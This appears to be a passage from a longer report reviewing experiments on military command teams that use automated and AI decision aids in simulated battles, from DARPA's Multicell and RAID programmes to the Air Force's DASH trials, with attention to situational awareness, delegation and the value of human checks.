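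There is less evidence on when to send a message. Clare and colleagues varied how often operators received prompts, but the experiments in the 2022 review compared smaller and larger amounts of information. Those experiments did not test whether operators learn more from an immediate message or from one delayed until they are less busy. Delaying a message would avoid some interruptions but leave the operator less time to intervene.

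The experiments also did not compare separate messages with periodic summaries. Suppose the operator at the base spends five minutes on an urgent radio call and returns to 16 messages. Among them are reports that Robot 2 has left the north fence and come back, Drone 4 has changed route twice, and Ground Robot 3 has left the east fence. A summary could leave out the changes that no longer matter and report that the east fence has no cover. But the software would have to select which changes to report, and it might leave out the two route changes that would have made the operator suspect jamming.

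## What happens when whole command teams use these systems in simulated battles?

Most experiments on delegation and reporting put one person at a console and gave the enemy little freedom to react. A command team can divide the work, with one member checking the software's choices while another watches the battle. But team members must also keep one another informed, and a capable opponent will hide, change tactics and exploit whatever they miss. The US Army and DARPA began testing command teams in simulated battles in the early 2000s.

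### Four officers and a robotic force

DARPA's *Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control* (2003), a call for research proposals, describes a prototype command system for Future Combat Systems, a networked force of lightly armoured vehicles, drones and ground robots that the Army was then planning. The force would depend less on armour and more on finding the enemy first and firing from a distance. The prototype put tasks that officers had handled on separate systems onto a single display, and its designers wanted to keep users informed without overburdening them. After four experiments, DARPA saw potential for a much smaller command staff.

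*Measurement Methods for Human Performance in Command and Control Simulation Experiments* (Sanders, 2003) reanalyses data from three of the experiments. Four active-duty lieutenant colonels sat in a simulated command vehicle with eight screens. They served as commander, battlespace manager, information manager and effects manager ("effects" is the military term for strikes, jamming and other action against a target). They directed robotic scouts, drones, ground sensors and missile launchers, along with crewed vehicles and infantry. Each experiment lasted two weeks and included 9 to 11 battles of 60 to 90 minutes against a Red Force.

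In *Human Performance Essential to Battle Command*, Lickteig, Sanders and colleagues described the challenge as creating an alliance of people and machines that improves command instead of impeding it. A new system can easily add work. In the first experiment, for example, a higher headquarters inspected pictures of targets to identify them and to judge whether an attack had destroyed them. In the second, the four officers had to do this themselves.

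In the one battle for which Sanders had a full record of computer use, the information manager performed 400 actions. Inspecting pictures accounted for 68 of them (17%) but took about a third of the time. That share of time is an estimate, because Sanders assumed that every untimed action took five seconds.

The officers reported significantly higher workload in harder battles in the second and third experiments, but not in the first. Sanders warned that the difficulty of the battles probably varied with their order, so practice or fatigue may have affected these ratings.

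### Could the weapons fire by themselves?

One entry in Sanders's list of the actions available to the officers covers creating alerts, automated filters and "auto fires". Others cover planning fires in advance, carrying out those plans, and confirming an alert. The officers' planning also included sets of instructions for how robots should respond to changing events. Operators could therefore exercise some control in advance by setting up some automatic firing.

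Sanders does not explain what conditions triggered an automatic shot, whether the system prompted for confirmation, or how the officers learned that a weapon had fired. A shot probably followed when a sensor report matched conditions the operator had chosen, but this is an inference from a list of codes that groups automatic fires with alerts and filters. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether officers kept track of shots they had authorised in advance.

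They also continued to fire by hand. In the recorded battle, the battlespace manager used one screen to select a target and fire a line-of-sight weapon six times in about 13 minutes. Each shot came two to ten seconds after the selection. The officer may have studied the targets earlier, but a few seconds leave little time to reconsider. The same screen crashed seven times and was out of use for more than nine minutes of the battle, which lasted less than 90.

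### Scoring what the soldiers knew

The Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control programme (2004 to 2007) extended this work to several units, a higher headquarters and soldiers on foot. US soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought a well-trained Red Force played by military professionals, while software calculated how vehicles moved, what sensors detected and what each shot hit. Alexander Kott's book *Battle of Cognition* (2008) covers the programme, and *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) summarises its main findings.

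The simulation let researchers compare three things at any moment: the true state of the battle, what the soldiers could have known from the available information, and what they appeared to know. Instruments recorded the first two, and the researchers inferred the third from the soldiers' conversations and actions. The scores took account of the number, location and condition of enemy forces and their priority as targets.

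As a simplified example of why priority matters, suppose the enemy has two missile launchers worth four points each and eight trucks worth one point each.

| | True state | Detected by sensors | Recognised by the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Trucks | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Points | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Share of the true total | 100% | 88% | 63% |

The staff missed only one of the eight vehicles the sensors detected. It was a launcher, so they scored 25 percentage points lower than they could have, and more sensors would not have closed that gap.

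This method avoids interruptions and self-ratings, but it may underestimate awareness, particularly in an experienced team that talks little. A soldier who notices a launcher but neither mentions it nor acts on it will seem unaware of it.

Kott and colleagues report that greater awareness led to clearly better results in battle. More specifically, they found that the difference between the information available to the two sides was a key predictor of the outcome, so the soldiers did better when they stopped the Red Force from seeing them. However, a commander may not understand all the information available, so this result is better evidence for the value of sensors and concealment than for the value of awareness itself.

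### Why good sensors were not enough

Commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time. They and their staffs often dismissed or misread correct reports, and they overestimated how complete their picture was. Kott and colleagues suggest that the advanced displays may have contributed by making people feel they could see everything. They also identify "belief persistence" as a common cause, in which people kept an early interpretation after the evidence contradicted it.

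Commanders who overestimated a threat slowed their advance to collect information they did not need. Those who underestimated it moved into close contact with the enemy before they knew enough, which put their soldiers at greater risk.

The staffs also had trouble keeping track of where their sensors had looked, and when. Gaps in coverage commonly went unnoticed and made ambushes more likely. On a map, a wood that a drone has searched without finding anything can look the same as one that no drone has visited. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an enemy vehicle is in each wood, and that a drone would find a vehicle 60% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the wood contains a vehicle is

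(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

The chance for the unvisited wood is still 50%. A commander would be wrong to treat either wood as empty, but the risk is much greater with the unvisited one.

More than half of all decisions in the experiments were about acquiring information. The sensors differed in range, speed, delay, who owned them and who could move them. Some commanders concentrated on managing the sensors and delegated other tasks. Participants considered "seeing" the hardest part of the job and "shooting" the easiest. They also found it difficult to assess damage after a strike, and uncertainty about which targets they had destroyed significantly reduced their awareness.

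These results complicate the idea that machines should gather information while people decide. In the Multicell battles the machines collected a lot of information, but people still had to direct the sensors, remember what the sensors had covered and interpret what they found. Automating collection saves a commander little attention if someone has to manage the automation throughout the battle.

### Talking and sharing a screen

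A second officer might catch a commander's mistake, but could also reinforce it. In one Multicell experiment, Kott and colleagues examined seven episodes in which a decision-maker consulted others. Awareness improved in three. In two, the conversation distracted the decision-maker from something more important, and in the other two it reinforced a wrong interpretation. This may happen because a colleague who says nothing can seem to agree. Seven episodes are too few to estimate how often consultation helps.

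Commanders often thought that subordinates understood their intentions because everyone could see the same display, but the subordinates could not work out those intentions from it. In a battle transcribed for the earlier experiments, the commander told a colleague to engage a target with a particular label as it crossed a line on the map. The colleague had to ask where it was, although all the workstations could show the same information. Shortly afterwards, the commander noticed that the enemy was moving faster than the friendly force and could only guess why.

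*Battle Command Teams' Workload* reports that command teams in another Future Combat Systems experiment failed to develop and improve a shared mental model, meaning a common understanding of the situation. The command level with the least experience had the highest and most consistent agreement. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was doctrine, training, organisation or the software, and recommended smaller experiments with well-trained teams that had worked together before. Agreement is also an imperfect goal, because team members can all share the same mistaken belief.

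It is also unclear how many people a team needs. DARPA hoped for a smaller staff, but according to *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016), experiments indicated that a unit with robots needs a soldier dedicated to controlling them and planning their missions. This work is mentally demanding and requires specialised training. The survey also reports that command structures combining several kinds of robots improved soldiers' situational awareness.

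### Replacing the staff's estimates with software

In another DARPA programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), researchers compared a human staff with software that estimated where the enemy was and predicted what it would do next. The programme ran from 2004 to 2008 and used war games in which infantry fought irregular forces in a city. A competent human staff helped the commander in half of the games, and estimates from the software replaced the staff in the other half.

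Kott and colleagues measured accuracy with something close to "circular error probable", the radius of a circle that contains half of all errors. If an estimate places five enemy teams 40, 60, 90, 150 and 700 metres from their true positions, the middle error is 90 metres. Smaller typical errors were associated with better results in the war games. But the measure gives little weight to a single large error, even though the team misplaced by 700 metres could be the one preparing an ambush.

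On average, the software's estimates had a significantly smaller error than the staff's. The software had none of the soldiers' experience, so the data must have contained enough information to make better estimates than the staff did. The researchers attributed most of the difference to human biases. Staff members often applied a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when the Red commander tried something new.

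Staffs that consulted one another more often also had less accurate awareness. Kott and colleagues suggest that collaboration used up mental effort. It is also plausible that poor awareness led to more consultation, since people talk more when they are confused or the battle is going badly.

The RAID result strongly supports giving commanders automatic estimates of enemy positions. However, it concerns the quality of the estimates and the outcome of the game. A commander could win with a good estimate without knowing how the software reached it, and might also struggle to notice when the software began to go wrong.

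### Nine officers and an Army prototype

In *Cooperative Interface Agents for Networked Command, Control, and Communications*, Wood, Zaientz and Lickteig (2006) tested software meant to act as a small virtual staff for the commander of a company with many uncrewed vehicles. One agent found a suitable vehicle for each task and asked the commander to approve the choice. A second sent the detailed orders, and a third collected status reports. If the enemy shot down a drone, the software could assign another. The commander could change the acceptable rate of drone losses, which is a simple condition on what the machines may do.

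Nine active-duty Army officers, all lieutenants or captains, used the prototype to attack a simulated enemy compound. An assistant operated the software for them, so the test was more about its functions than its controls. Eight completed the mission. The ninth was the only one without a background in armoured units, and seemed to have more trouble with tactics than with the display.

Two of the nine took the SAGAT test and got 10 of 16 answers right. They answered six of eight correctly at the start of the mission, just after a briefing and a rehearsal, and four of eight about seven minutes in. The sample is tiny, but the second score better reflects what the officers learned from the system during a battle.

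Both officers knew which enemy force was the greatest threat, but neither knew how many casualties their own force had suffered. To find out, they would have had to select their units one at a time on the planning display. Wood and colleagues concluded that the system needed to show each unit's state and the company's overall strength more clearly. This gap also matters for delegation, because software that automatically replaces lost vehicles can keep a plan going while the commander loses track of how little of the force is left.

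Both officers also correctly predicted what the enemy would do in the next five minutes. The simulation made this easier, because its enemy stayed in a fixed defence and the map always showed the enemy's true positions.

In questionnaires and interviews, the officers were mostly positive and often asked for more automation. They particularly liked automatic notices about information the commander had marked as critical. But some could not understand why the software had assigned certain units to certain objectives, and were frustrated that they could not override it. They wanted the system to explain its decisions on request, and they hesitated to trust a machine with battlefield decisions. They also noted that real commanders spend much of their time talking to superiors and neighbouring units, which the test left out.

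### When a robot's competence varies

An operator who does not trust a machine can take over from it, but has to know when this is worthwhile. *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of how people learn this. Twelve people aged 18 to 25 each controlled an armed ground robot in a simulated reconnaissance platoon. Each worked without other participants, alongside a virtual drone controller and an experimenter who gave the orders.

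The robot had to find and shoot six enemies. Its firing competence was low, medium or high, and each participant completed five missions at each level. Participants could improve its aim by driving it closer to the enemy, but were told to take over only if they expected this to shorten the mission. About halfway through each mission, they answered one SAGAT question.

The low-competence robot almost always missed unless the participant intervened. Missions took longer at first, but over the five attempts participants completed them faster and reported less workload, apparently because they had learned to move the robot closer. With the medium-competence robot, they barely improved. Freedy and colleagues suggest that people adapted better to a robot with an obvious weakness than to one whose competence was harder to judge.

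Participants who began with the least competent robot also drove the better ones manually over longer distances later than those who began with the most competent robot. Similarly, a command team that first uses a poor version of a planning tool might keep overriding it after the developers have fixed it. Twelve young adults driving one robot are weak evidence about trained staffs, but it is easy to overlook the order in which a staff uses different versions of a tool in a trial.

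### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of short experiments, called DASH, in which companies build AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other weapons during an operation. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (US Department of War, 2025) describes the second experiment, held in Las Vegas. Six industry teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, then spent two weeks building and testing software to help the crews choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The software made recommendations, and the Air Force said it aimed to assist the operators' judgement.

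The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each of the 6,000 would need more than 33 hours to review them. In practice, software has to rank or filter the options before the operator judges the few that remain, so an important decision is delegated to the software.

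In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Developers can fix some errors quickly once they have found them. But at 70%, 90 of 300 recommendations would be invalid, and a crew in combat cannot wait for a developer to find out why.

The next experiment, DASH 3, moved from choosing a weapon to generating a course of action, which is a candidate plan for accomplishing a mission. It preceded a larger event called MASH in May 2026. The Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, while the machines took less than a minute and up to 97% of their plans were viable.

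This large advantage in speed and quality makes it hard to defend a rule that people should draw up every plan themselves. However, "up to 97%" describes the best result, not the average. The percentages also cover all the plans produced, so a crew that writes several and executes only the best may do better than 48% implies.

Human checks can also prevent few mistakes when most plans are already good. If 97% of plans are viable, an operator who catches 70% of the bad ones removes only 2.1 mistakes per 100 plans. If wrongly rejecting a good plan counts as one mistake, the check does more harm than good once the operator rejects more than about one good plan in 46. This comparison overstates the harm of a wrong rejection if the software can immediately supply another good plan, because only a little time is lost. It also leaves out the harm done if each additional check delays an urgent decision.

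Bad plans would also be rare. An operator who reviewed ten plans an hour would see one roughly every three hours and twenty minutes, and people tend to stop checking when errors are that infrequent. If the bad plans shared a cause, such as a false report about enemy air defences, they might instead arrive together and look equally convincing.

The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload, performance and teamwork during the second experiment. According to the Department of War, the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre of the process, but its account includes no workload figures or awareness results. Speed and plan quality do not measure what operators understood, because a battle manager could approve an excellent plan in 40 seconds without knowing which aircraft it left unprotected or which assumption, if wrong, would make it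 fail.

### What carries over to combat?

These trials are closer to military command than most laboratory studies because they used experienced participants and, in several cases, a live opponent. The failures are harder to dismiss because lieutenant colonels, active-duty soldiers and competent staffs still misread information in front of them. More training alone may therefore not be enough, though it could help if it taught people to look for gaps in sensor coverage or to challenge their first interpretation. General military experience evidently did not guarantee that they would do so.

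The information in the simulations was often better than it would be in combat. *Kinetic and Cyber* describes estimating hidden enemy positions as a central task of RAID, but in the first phase of the experiments in *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016), both sides knew the location, strength and movement of all forces. That phase could test predictions about the enemy's next move, but not the ability to find hidden forces. The map in the Army prototype's test also gave users better information than they would have in combat. People in such trials would probably have lower awareness scores if some reports were missing or false.

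Communications present a similar problem. After its first four experiments, DARPA still had to add radio jamming and realistic network effects to the simulation. The RAID games took place in an area one kilometre square, with fighters mostly on foot. If a team moves at five kilometres an hour and its commander loses contact for six minutes, it could be anywhere within 500 metres of its last known position, an area equal to almost four fifths of the battlefield. A display that kept showing the old position would be worse than a blank one. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 Iraq war had poor communications, and its display presented wrong information as certain.

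Deception could favour either people or machines. RAID's staffs did badly against a Red commander who kept changing tactics, and the software did better on average. But an enemy who knows how the software makes its estimates can design a deception around them, such as moving decoys in a pattern that the software classifies as an attack. A person who finds the pattern suspiciously neat might then judge better than the software. An average error across many games gives little information about performance against an enemy who has studied the system.

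The stakes and duration of combat are the hardest to reproduce. The early command teams fought for 60 to 90 minutes at a time, and nobody died if they fired at the wrong target. In combat, fear and lack of sleep would probably reduce attention. Operators might check targets more carefully because they could kill friendly soldiers or civilians, or approve shots faster because they could be killed themselves. The simulated battles can't reliably predict which effect would be stronger.

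Newer AI has made some of the older results obsolete. The command systems of the early 2000s relied on stored expert rules, so their planning abilities are a poor guide to what current software can do. The DASH results are much more relevant. Better software could also remove some of the causes of poor awareness that the Multicell researchers found, for example by marking places no sensor has searched or warning a commander when new reports contradict an earlier assessment.

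Human attention has not improved at the same rate. The Multicell staffs already had more information than they could interpret, and a tool that adds hundreds of options to each problem could make this worse unless it also reduces how much people have to read. Commanders were found to be right about the available information only 60% of the time. That figure may be different for a staff with modern AI, but a high rate of viable plans is not evidence that it has risen.
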